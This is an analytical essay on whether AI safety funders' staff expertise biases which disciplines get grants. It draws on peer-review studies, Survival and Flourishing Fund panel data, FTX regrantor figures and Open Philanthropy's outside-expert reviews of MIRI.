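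In AI safety, this would favour people grantmakers already know, whatever their discipline. A lawyer who had spent two years at an AI safety organisation, for example, might do better than an unknown computer scientist. Cotra recalls that Open Philanthropy once judged technical applicants largely by whether they were impressive researchers, which fits this pattern.

Specialists can judge proposals in their own field more harshly than outsiders do and still approve more of them. A proposal needs a very high score to win a grant, and specialists can be confident enough to give one when outsiders can't. With the noise levels in the earlier worked example and a funding bar of 1, a specialist who marked every proposal down by a third of a standard deviation would still approve about 7 percent of them, compared with 1.3 percent for an outsider who marked nothing down. Their approval rates would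 be equal only if the specialist's markdown reached a full standard deviation.

That calculation assumes that specialists' scores are more spread out than strangers' scores. Gallo and colleagues found that they were, but Boudreau and colleagues did not. If the spread is the same, harsher specialists approve fewer proposals. So the findings can be compatible, but the calculation can't fully explain the conflict.

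The remaining differences between these findings may depend on how far the reviewer's field was from the proposal's. Boudreau and colleagues caution that their evaluators differed more like neighbouring subfields than like separate disciplines. A heart specialist reading a proposal on diabetes can see its merits but miss its faults, and so rate it generously, while a computer scientist reading a proposal on accident liability may miss its merits too. If so, reviewers would be most generous towards work at a moderate distance from their own and less generous towards work in another discipline. This would fit the low marks that Porter and Rossini found for work from other disciplines, as well as the two biomedical studies in which specialists were harsher. However, none of these studies tested the whole range of distances, and Porter and Rossini's sample of funded projects may have exaggerated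 how harsh outsiders are.

The expertise argument depends on how reviewers treat disciplines other than their own, and the evidence is weakest on this point. In the best experiment, a modest lack of expertise made people more easily impressed than specialists, and perhaps too easily impressed. If grantmakers with training in computer science judged legal work the same way, they would fund too much of it, and much of what they funded would be poor.

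### From science panels to AI safety staff

NIH reviewers are working scientists, so they may benefit when their own field gets money and attention. Salaried grantmakers, such as those at Coefficient, have less to gain because they don't apply for the grants they recommend, though they may have friends among the applicants or hope to return to research. The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers worked in the field themselves and were more like NIH reviewers, so the favouritism Li measured is probably a better guide to that fund than to Coefficient.

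Salaried staff may also lack some of the knowledge that made the NIH's reviewers useful despite their bias. Those reviewers were active in the area they judged. A grantmaker who left machine learning research three years ago still knows more about it than a lawyer does, but may no longer know which results other researchers have failed to reproduce. Li's estimate that expertise slightly outweighs favouritism is weak evidence about a funder whose staff have less of both.

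Whether harsh specialists reduce funding for their own field depends on how the funder compares fields. The NIH converts each score into a rank among the applications that the same committee considered that year, so a field loses nothing if its specialists are severe with everybody. If all fields face the same threshold, a funder that hires an economist who sees faults others had missed might make fewer economics grants, though the remaining ones would probably be better. A funder could correct for each grantmaker's severity, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest, but it would need enough scores from each one to measure it.

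Relying on one investigator also gives more weight to personal quirks. *Research Funding*, which argues for allocating some science grants by lottery, cites an analysis of 18,959 NIH applications and 14,041 reviewers. The analysis estimated that reviewer bias affected about a quarter of funding decisions, even though committees made them. When only a few applications can succeed, one negative opinion is often enough to get a proposal rejected. The choice of investigator could matter even more when a funder relies on only one.

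Full-time grantmakers do have the advantage of more practice than occasional reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), a study of 134,000 reviews from four funders, describes earlier research in which people who rated many applications were stricter and more reliable than people who rated few. It also cites an analysis of over 50,000 European Union applications, in which reviewers with experience of a particular scheme disagreed less. But experienced reviewers may agree because they have learned the same habits.

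AI safety investigators also have more time than the evaluators in these studies. The medical scientists scored six-page proposals alone, while a Coefficient investigator may spend weeks on a project and can ask the applicant to explain it. Porter and Rossini recommended a similar exchange for interdisciplinary work, in which reviewers would send comments to the applicant and read the reply before giving a score. Not knowing a field should therefore matter less during a full investigation than at the first stage, when staff see only a short form. A funder that wanted to compare its staff's judgement with specialists' should start with those forms.

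None of this research covers active grantmaking. The medical school described only the disease it wanted to fight and invited everyone at the university to apply, partly to attract varied ideas. Even if non-specialists are generous towards unfamiliar work when they see it, that won't help a project if no grantmaker has asked for it.

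## Do funders with different evaluators support different fields?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran something close to an experiment on this question in 2024 and 2025, when three panels of recommenders judged the same pool of applications and spent the same donor's money. If the panels favoured different work, a shortage of applicants or the donor's restrictions can't easily explain it. Comparisons between separate funders are weaker evidence, because the funders' aims differ as well as their evaluators.

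### Three panels spending one donor's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had six recommenders on its Main panel and three each on its Fairness and Freedom panels. According to *S-Process Tracks*, it added the two smaller panels because a bipartisan consensus can neglect values that would benefit everyone. It wanted reviewers who "specifically espouse" fairness or freedom, whatever their discipline.

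The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names half of that year's recommenders. The Main panel included the blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus. Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face, was on the Fairness panel in 2024 and 2025. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the AI researcher Bálint Gyevnár joined her in 2025. Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI, were on the Freedom panel in both years.

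The fund publishes what each panel recommended for each charity, but it doesn't sort the grants by discipline. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the 89 recipients' websites to sort them by cause, and put about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million under AI, a category that combines computer science with law and journalism. The fund's published recommendations do show that the panels differed sharply over which charities to fund.

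| Panel | Total, 2024 | Paid to universities, 2024 | Total, 2025 | Paid to universities, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $11.78M | $4,000 (0.03%) | $14.97M | $48,000 (0.3%) |
| Freedom | $3.29M | $0 | $13.99M | $48,000 (0.3%) |
| Fairness | $2.26M | $1.13M (50%) | $1.80M | $341,000 (19%) |

The Fairness panel's university grants in 2024 included $326,000 for an AI governance lab at Brown and $163,000 for a lab at the University of Rhode Island. That year, 93 percent of the money the panel recommended went to groups that neither of the other panels supported. The university figures are slightly low for every panel, because some university centres receive their grants through another charity.

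The Main panel probably didn't think highly of these labs, since it had five times as much to spend as the Fairness panel and recommended only $4,000 for universities. Recommending nothing for a lab isn't necessarily a rejection, though, because additional money is worth less once another panel has paid for the most important things.

The Fairness panel's choices differed from the Main panel's more in subject and type of institution than in discipline. Its largest university grant, $365,000, supported Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Rhode Island lab works on machine learning. The Main panel also supported legal work, although none of its named members is known as a lawyer. In 2024 it recommended $357,000, or 3 percent of its money, for three groups with "law" or "legal" in their names. The Fairness panel recommended $263,000, or 12 percent of its money, for two legal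 charities, JUSTICE and Foxglove. In 2025 the Main panel recommended $251,000 for two groups with "legal" in their names, and the Fairness panel gave them nothing.

In 2024 a history project got $27,000 without the support of any panel. The project was History Lab at Columbia University, which uses data analysis to study government archives. The fund calculated the grant using a "synthetic mean" recommender, an imaginary recommender whose valuations are the average of everyone else's. Averaging helps projects that many people like moderately. The rest of the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, which suits an unfamiliar field only if somebody on a panel knows it well.

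The experiment also starts after applicants have been screened. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won a small advance grant from a "speculator", a trusted person whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. Over 95 percent of the applications that past panels evaluated had received such a grant. If speculators turn away historians or economists, the panels will seldom see their applications.

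### When the evaluators changed

All the named members of the Main panel were new in 2025, though anonymous members may have stayed on. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal goal-directed system would reason and act. If evaluators favour what they know, the Main panel should have started giving more to this work.

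In 2024 the Main panel recommended nothing for the one research programme on the list that clearly belonged to this specialism. In 2025, with new members, it recommended $634,000, or 4.2 percent of its money, for six groups and individuals in the field. But the Freedom panel, whose two named members were the same in both years, also raised its share, from 3.1 to 4.9 percent. Five of the six recipients were not on the 2024 list and may not have applied that year. More applications would explain some of the rise in both panels. The Main panel's share rose by more, so its new members may have contributed. They could also have influenced the Freedom panel, since recommenders discuss applications with one another.

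The institute itself received $1.56 million from the Freedom panel and $46,000 from the Main panel. Bourgon and Soares presumably could not judge their own employer, so the split is weak evidence of what the Main panel thought of the institute.

The biggest change between the two years was the rise in the Freedom panel's share of all recommended money from 17 to 41 percent, which had no obvious connection to who was evaluating. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected each of the two smaller panels to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but the Freedom panel recommended $13.99 million and the Fairness panel recommended less than $2 million. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender, so these totals probably reflect his confidence in the people on each panel as well as the applications they liked. An evaluator with unusual knowledge can direct only as much money as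 the donor entrusts to them, and the donor may not know enough about the field to judge the evaluator.

The Fairness panel's choices also became less distinctive. Only 28 percent of its 2025 money went to groups that neither of the other panels supported, down from 93 percent. That year the Freedom panel had enough money to support almost everyone a little, and recommenders on all panels often backed applications aimed at another track. The Freedom panel also recommended one of the round's largest grants for bringing other disciplines into AI safety, about $1 million for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. That group recruits researchers from fields such as biology and social science, and the Main panel recommended $12,000 for it.

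### Regrantors at the FTX Future Fund

In 2022, the Future Fund, part of the FTX Foundation, began a larger trial. It gave temporary budgets to regrantors, people outside its staff who could choose grants. *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, by Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), describes more than 100 regrantors with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours.

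*Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* says the fund wanted regrantors with expertise in its areas of interest, good judgement and varied networks, who would have ideas staff were likely to miss. The fund leaned towards people without easy access to money. It decided not to publish their names, so outsiders can't match the grants to the regrantors' training.

The fund published grants by area for regrantors and for its open call, in which staff judged public applications. Subtracting both from the overall totals gives approximate figures for the grants that staff found themselves.

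| How the fund found the grant | Total | AI | Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe | Effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | $31M | $11M (35%) | $1M (3%) | $7M (23%) |
| Open call | $27M | $5M (19%) | $12M (44%) | $3M (11%) |
| Staff | $73M | $4M (5%) | $17M (23%) | $24M (33%) |

Regrantors put a much larger share into AI than staff did, but a few big grants dominate the figures. A $5 million grant to the nonprofit research lab Ought for an AI research assistant made up almost half of the regrantors' AI money. Without it, AI would have been about 23 percent of their total. The figures are also grouped by cause rather than by discipline, so a biosecurity grant could have paid for a vaccine researcher or a lawyer.

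One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a job at a law firm. Staff might have liked the proposal just as much, but they would have had to come across the paper first.

This seems to have been typical. Beckstead and colleagues thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors funded, but would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion much weight. So only around $6 million of the $31 million depended on trusting someone else's judgement. The program made up for staff not knowing about projects much more than for their being unable to assess them. That fits the earlier concern that limited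 expertise has larger effects in active grantmaking than in passive.

The regrantors' pay may have discouraged unusual choices. Part of it depended on whether the Future Fund later supported the projects they had started, so regrantors could earn more by anticipating what its staff would like. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

The fund also let over 50 people recommend grants without giving them a budget, and it decided partly at random who got this role and who got a budget. Comparing the two groups' grants could have shown how much having a budget changes what gets funded. The fund collapsed in November 2022, before publishing such a comparison.

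Lightcone Commons, the newer scheme in which donors choose which evaluators to follow, may produce better evidence. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* acknowledges that many projects need an expert in the field to evaluate them. Donors can see evaluators' records and learn whose advice has been reliable. But specialists in small fields may not find the work worthwhile, because evaluators receive 2 percent of the money donors allocate to them. An economist who directs $500,000 to a few economics projects would earn $10,000, while a generalist who directs $10 million would earn $200,000.

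### Governments and mainstream foundations

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, opened its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million and partners from several countries. It invited proposals from complexity theory, cryptography, economics, game theory and cognitive science, as well as machine learning. The institute's staff had already worked out how each field might help keep AI systems under control. Technical staff can therefore support other disciplines when they see a use for them. Most of the fields they chose work with mathematics or experiments, and the call did not include law or history.

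The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, announced in 2023, offered $20 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The foundation normally relies on panels of outside scientists to review proposals, so people other than Open Philanthropy's staff were judging proposals for its money. But the foundation's computing directorate ran the programme, and its subject was the safety of systems that use machine learning, so the funders had chosen the discipline before reviewers saw any proposals.

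Mainstream American foundations have chosen quite different subjects. In October 2025, ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford and Mellon, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. These foundations have many staff with experience in rights, law, the arts and social science. They also have different goals, since most of them want AI to serve the public, and preventing a catastrophe is at most a small part of that.

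The Packard Foundation has supported both kinds of work. It is one of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI, and it also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which four leading AI companies and several philanthropic partners set up in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, that fund has over $10 million for research on frontier models, including standard tests of what they can do. Each fund's purpose probably determined the fields it supported more than Packard's staff did. But the Meridian Institute, not Packard's staff, initially managed the AI Safety Fund, so the funds' evaluators also differed.

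The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds work even further from AI safety. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). No AI safety funder has a comparable list. Even if Coefficient hired the people who chose these groups, it would have little reason to fund a theatre's experiments with AI, because those experiments would not reduce catastrophic risk.

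### Strategy before staff

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance for years, and his public explanations mostly concern strategy. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written in 2021, he described three obstacles to finding good grants. Few people had the right skills and were also sympathetic to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy could have funded others, but it didn't know which intermediate goals, such as a particular law or treaty, would make a good outcome more likely. Research might have identified those goals, but it was hard to define a project that would do so if the researchers weren't thinking about the long-term future.

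The second obstacle would remain even if Open Philanthropy hired more specialists. A competition lawyer can predict whether a merger case against an AI company would succeed, but that expertise doesn't settle whether a slower AI industry would be safer. Muehlhauser reported that experienced people in the field disagreed even about that. A funder that doesn't know what it wants a law to achieve has a good reason to fund research before lobbying.

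Three years later, posting as lukeprog, Muehlhauser gave much the same reason for the overall mix of grants. Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risks were, which mattered most and what could reduce them, so it had spent most of its AI money on training people and basic research, and less on promoting specific policies. Yet he wrote in the same post that AI companies needed substantial regulation.

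This explains why research predominates without assuming any bias among staff. But the strategy also depended on whom staff had talked to. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with "veterans" of longtermist AI governance. A former legislative aide might have drawn a different lesson from the same uncertainty, because Congress often acts before researchers agree, and a group that waits may have no allies when a bill comes up. Staff members' training can therefore influence a strategy long before anyone uses it to judge a proposal.

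Other funders have chosen their subject before their evaluators. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each worth $2 million to $4 million. Its organisers wanted to support work that earlier rounds might have missed, and said they would pick recommenders with relevant backgrounds for each subject. Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. A funder that works this way will have climate experts funding climate projects, but their expertise will not be why the money went to climate change.

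### What donors will allow

Good Ventures limits what Coefficient's staff can do, and those limits have changed while many of the staff stayed. For example, Good Ventures now considers, case by case, more of the right-of-centre policy work that it was reluctant to fund in 2024.

Muehlhauser said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them in the previous year. Applicants whose projects Good Ventures wouldn't consider had to persuade Open Philanthropy's staff and then one of these donors, who turned down most of the staff's recommendations. But Muehlhauser said that right-of-centre groups had consistently found money with his team's help.

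Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, thought the limits mattered much more. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, including for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the share could be much lower in AI governance. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast whose hosts call it one-sided, Habryka argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. Habryka said that projects then had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka now runs a rival way of distributing money, so he has a reason to stress the existing one's failings.

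If Habryka is right, unfamiliar projects would be at a disadvantage even if staff understood them perfectly. A university machine learning lab looks safe to any donor, but someone has to explain why a new group that lobbies conservative politicians may be just as safe. Habryka also expected staff to become worse at estimating the value of work that Good Ventures disliked, because repeated disagreement with a donor is uncomfortable. The donor's limits would then cause the lack of expertise, and hiring specialists would not help for long.

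The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes a different donor's money, and its 2024 grants suggest that people without a career in lobbying will fund lobbyists if they think political action is urgent and the donor doesn't mind. Its largest recommendation, $1.62 million, went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group. The Main panel recommended almost all of this, and none of its named members was a professional lobbyist. Speculators had already advanced $1.12 million of it, so the panel was partly confirming an earlier decision. The same round also recommended $288,000 for Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy. The Main panel recommended $185,000 of this, the Freedom panel $64,000 and the Fairness panel nothing.

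### Good applicants and different worries

The Future Fund hoped its open call would attract founders from outside its usual circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk. It publicised the call widely, gave many examples of possible projects and kept the form short. It received more than 1,700 applications, but few came from such founders. Staff funded 69 applications, about 4 percent, and estimated that they could do more than twice as much good per hour in other ways. This is some evidence that good applicants are scarce outside the field, but it is limited because the call was open for only three weeks, and an economist with no previous interest in AI could hardly have designed a good project in that time.

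The Fairness panel found plenty to support among applications that the other panels also saw. Either the other panels passed over good projects, or the Fairness panel accepted work that wasn't good enough. Nobody has assessed the grants' results in a way that would settle this. The panel may also have attracted more applicants. The fund created its tracks partly to encourage strong supporters of fairness and freedom to apply, and people are more likely to apply if they expect a sympathetic reader. A funder that sees few applications from a discipline therefore can't assume that few people in it would be interested.

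Specialists may also know their subject well but care about a different problem than the funder does. A labour economist may want to study wages, while an AI safety funder wants to know whether rapid automation could leave governments unable to control AI. The funder might then reject the economist's proposal because it doesn't fit the funder's mission, even if the economist thinks the funder didn't understand the economics.

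Open Philanthropy did not require grantees to share its outlook. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of its governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. In 2024 he said that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. But a grantee who doesn't share the funder's worry needs a more precise assignment, and someone on the staff has to know the discipline well enough to write it. A funder without an economist might turn down a labour economist whose aims differ from its own because nobody could suggest how to change the project. A better-informed grantmaker could have overcome that mismatch.

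### Why mission and expertise are hard to separate

Funders choose their evaluators to suit their aims. A foundation that cares about civil rights hires civil rights lawyers, and a funder that fears losing control of AI hires people who have studied that possibility. Comparing the two funders can't show whether the lawyers fund legal work because they understand it or because the foundation set out to protect rights. Adding more funders doesn't help if those with different aims always have different kinds of staff.

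The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels avoid part of this problem because they had the same donor and the same applications. But the fund chose two of the panels for their values. The Fairness panel may have supported university labs because its members could judge academic work well, because they cared more about the harms these labs study, or because they knew the people there.

Two funders can also have very different evaluators and still agree. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient was happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees generously. The fund's recommenders and Coefficient's staff both come largely from a small community with similar ideas about the danger. Muehlhauser did not know many of the other grantees, but he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some,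 and he wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made the same choices. At least some of the funders' disagreement therefore comes from what each has learned about particular groups rather than from their evaluators' academic training.

A cleaner test would be to give two panels with the same view of AI risk but different training the same instructions, budget and applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could run one cheaply, because it already recruits new recommenders for every round. It also lets past recommenders publish their valuations from before they talked to colleagues and from the end of the process. The earlier valuations would be more useful, because they record what a philosopher or a computer scientist thought of an application before hearing from anyone else.

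## Outside advisers: what happened when funders used them

A funder whose staff don't know a field can ask someone who does. In the worked example earlier, consulting one independent specialist recovered about half the value lost to the grantmaker's ignorance. The fullest records of AI safety funders using outside advice come from Open Philanthropy's first years in the field, when it relied on outside scientists and published long accounts of its decisions. Much less is public about advice on policy grants, and most of it comes from a disappointed applicant.

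### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held an AI conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute invited proposals for about $6 million of that. Nearly 300 applied. AI experts reviewed the first round. In late June a panel chose 37 projects from the finalists, funding about one applicant in eight, according to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.

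The winners worked in computer science, law, policy, economics and other fields. They included a Carnegie Mellon project on AI systems that explain their decisions, a Stanford study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of AI weapons, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy. So the expert panel funded work outside machine learning. But the institute had asked for variety, including centres for policy and forecasting, so the range of fields reflects that request as well as the panel's judgement. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether lawyers and economists succeeded as often as computer scientists.

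Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely because it intended to add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. The institute had polled its reviewers and given Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were high quality. Open Philanthropy thought the proposals were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. The institute hoped for Open Philanthropy's money, which gave it a reason to present the applications favourably.

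Even so, $6 million would have left promising proposals unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy promised at least $1 million more. After attending the panel's meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The panel's ranking therefore helped determine the size of the grant. Amodei's influence is harder to isolate, because GiveWell describes no case in which Amodei and Lempel disagreed.

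Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, although it was already at the front of AI research. AI experts had reviewed the proposals, so unfamiliarity with the field probably did not cause the gap. Open Philanthropy pointed instead to the terms of the competition. The institute, on the advice of the first-round reviewers, had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Leading laboratories have little reason to write a long application for a small sum, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Applicants were also unsure which research qualified and whether to negotiate with their universities over a 15 percent cap on overheads.

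This explanation is partly a guess, because Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask the people who withdrew for their reasons, and the applicants who told it they were considering withdrawing all stayed in. If the explanation is right, the experts' advice about budgets helped to keep out work that they were well able to judge. Open Philanthropy decided that in future competitions it would ask people from the field to comment on the application process and on messages to applicants before anything went out. Their comments would probably matter even more for a call aimed at lawyers or historians, since AI safety staff know less about what those applicants expect from a grant.

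Open Philanthropy continued to support the model. According to Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, it gave the institute a further $100,000 in May 2017, mainly to run another call for proposals, this time for technical research.

### Twelve reviewers for one institute

Few people could judge the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was outside mainstream academia and did mathematical research that often belonged to no established subfield. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving it about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers.

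MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the external reviewers. Three papers had two external reviews each, but the paper on self-reference had only one, because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone else with the right background. The fifth result, logical induction, was unpublished, and MIRI asked to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program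 officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and its relevance to safety. The staff and technical advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. Reviewers generally found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

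Before the reviews began, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of how the external reviewers would respond. He expected them to be unenthusiastic. He published the forecasts afterwards in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Subject of the paper | Forecast: good | Forecast: middling | Forecast: bad | Reception |
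|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in a theorem prover | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive, according to its one external reviewer |
| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Learning with unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressed, and one reviewer found gaps in the proofs |

Soares was right about the general reception but wrong on two points. He had given the paper on self-reference only a 10 percent chance of a good review, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. One external reviewer wrote that problems in the proofs left the result on delays unestablished, though probably repairable. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. The reviewer had found problems that neither the applicant nor, as far as the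 published reviews show, the funder's own advisers had noticed.

MIRI also argued that busy reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Its senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written beforehand that the ideas most useful for safety would probably look simple once found, and that difficult proofs were a sign of confusion about the subject. If he was right, a reviewer who rewards difficulty will mark down the most useful work. This position is coherent, but a group that had achieved nothing could argue the same, and it makes MIRI's progress nearly impossible for an outsider to check.

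### What the reviews changed

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It said it rejected the larger grant mainly because of its reservations about the research, which the reviews had helped to form. Dewey later said the technical advisers' assessment was probably the most important reason to treat AI researchers' lack of interest in this work as a bad sign. So the advice probably reduced the grant, perhaps by as much as $1 million a year, although nobody recorded what staff would have recommended without it.

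Open Philanthropy gave reasons other than the reviews for funding MIRI at all. MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, it might attract more researchers to the field, its staff had spent a great deal of time on the review, and its work might turn out to be better than it looked. After the reviews, Open Philanthropy still thought a case could be made for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It picked $500,000 largely because that sum would signal its attitude accurately, and because it expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers.

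Different advisers would probably have reached the same verdict on technical quality. Soares agreed with much of what the reviewers wrote, including nearly all of a review concluding that the paper on delays added very little to existing knowledge. He considered the papers on delays and inductive coherence interesting mainly in combination. The choice of papers may have mattered more than the choice of advisers. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, to learn what an additional employee might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped to write. MIRI had listed another paper, on a problem in game theory, that Soares gave at least a 40 percent chance of a good external review, but it was not among the five.

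The verdict on relevance depended more on who was asked. The technical advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They and the staff felt that safety research works best alongside the most advanced machine learning, a view Open Philanthropy described as an intuition. Soares traced most of the disagreement to how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a theory of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Computer scientists have no special authority on either of those questions. The advisers' condition about deep learning has held up well, since deep learning produced today's most capable systems, but this doesn't settle whether more theory would have made those systems safer.

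Christiano had thought about these problems longest and was the most optimistic of the advisers. The only external reviewer Open Philanthropy could find for the paper on self-reference was also among the most impressed. Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite among medical scientists, who marked proposals close to their own work more harshly. Perhaps these two readers were more favourable because they understood the work, but people seldom spend years on a problem they find unpromising, so the few who are qualified to judge an obscure subject may be unusually sympathetic to it.

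Philosophers might have raised the overall assessment, but none of the external reviewers was a philosopher. MIRI also worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, but none of the five papers in the review was about it. In 2017 Dewey was fairly sure that the decision theory work was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because of conversations with a few philosophers who had examined it seriously. Praise from philosophers would have counted against the comparison with an unsupervised student, though it would not have shown that MIRI's work made AI safer.

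### One enthusiastic expert

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Nick Beckstead led the investigation for this grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had also led the 2016 investigation, so a change of lead investigator doesn't explain the increase in funding.

Open Philanthropy said it made this grant mainly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction result and praised it highly. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by both the machine learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but was now more confident that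 the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

A philosopher of science objected on the EA Forum that a panel should have judged such a large grant. When she asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning, so outsiders can't judge the review. Giving the review a lot of weight could still have been sensible. Suppose a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of being enthusiastic if the work is valuable and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. If the odds start out even, an enthusiastic review raises the probability that the work is valuable to 80 percent, while a lukewarm one lowers it only to 46 percent. About eight independent lukewarm reviews would cancel one enthusiastic review.

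Open Philanthropy had heard from twelve reviewers in 2016, and most were lukewarm. But the eight external reviewers had not seen logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work, so their opinions counted only partly against it. The enthusiast's praise is weaker evidence if Open Philanthropy asked many experts about logical induction, and it did not say how many it had asked. If each expert has a one in twenty chance of admiring worthless work, a funder that asks twenty experts has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one admirer.

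Open Philanthropy's wish to keep grantees independent may also have influenced the amount. It aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget and usually preferred not to exceed that share with its grantees, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI again in February 2019, without relying on a new technical review. It awarded a further grant, which later additions brought to $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before, but it let a committee's combined judgements set the amount, which was closer to delegating the decision than to taking advice. While the two grants overlapped, MIRI was receiving about $2.6 million a year, five times the 2016 figure. Open Philanthropy reported no general change of mind among its technical advisers over the same period.

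### Informal advice on policy grants

Nobody has published a comparable review of a lobbying group. Green-Lowe accepted that most of the large AI safety funders at least occasionally consult people they regard as political experts. He objected that many of these people were too junior, based on private conversations in which he had heard that some were on their first fellowship in Congress and had only recently moved to Washington. Someone who has worked there only under divided government may predict poorly what Congress will do when one party has full control.

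He blamed personal networks for this. Few senior political advocates belong to the effective altruism movement, so the advocates grantmakers know best tend to be young. He accepted that grantmakers discount inexperienced advisers somewhat, but suspected they still gave friends too much weight.

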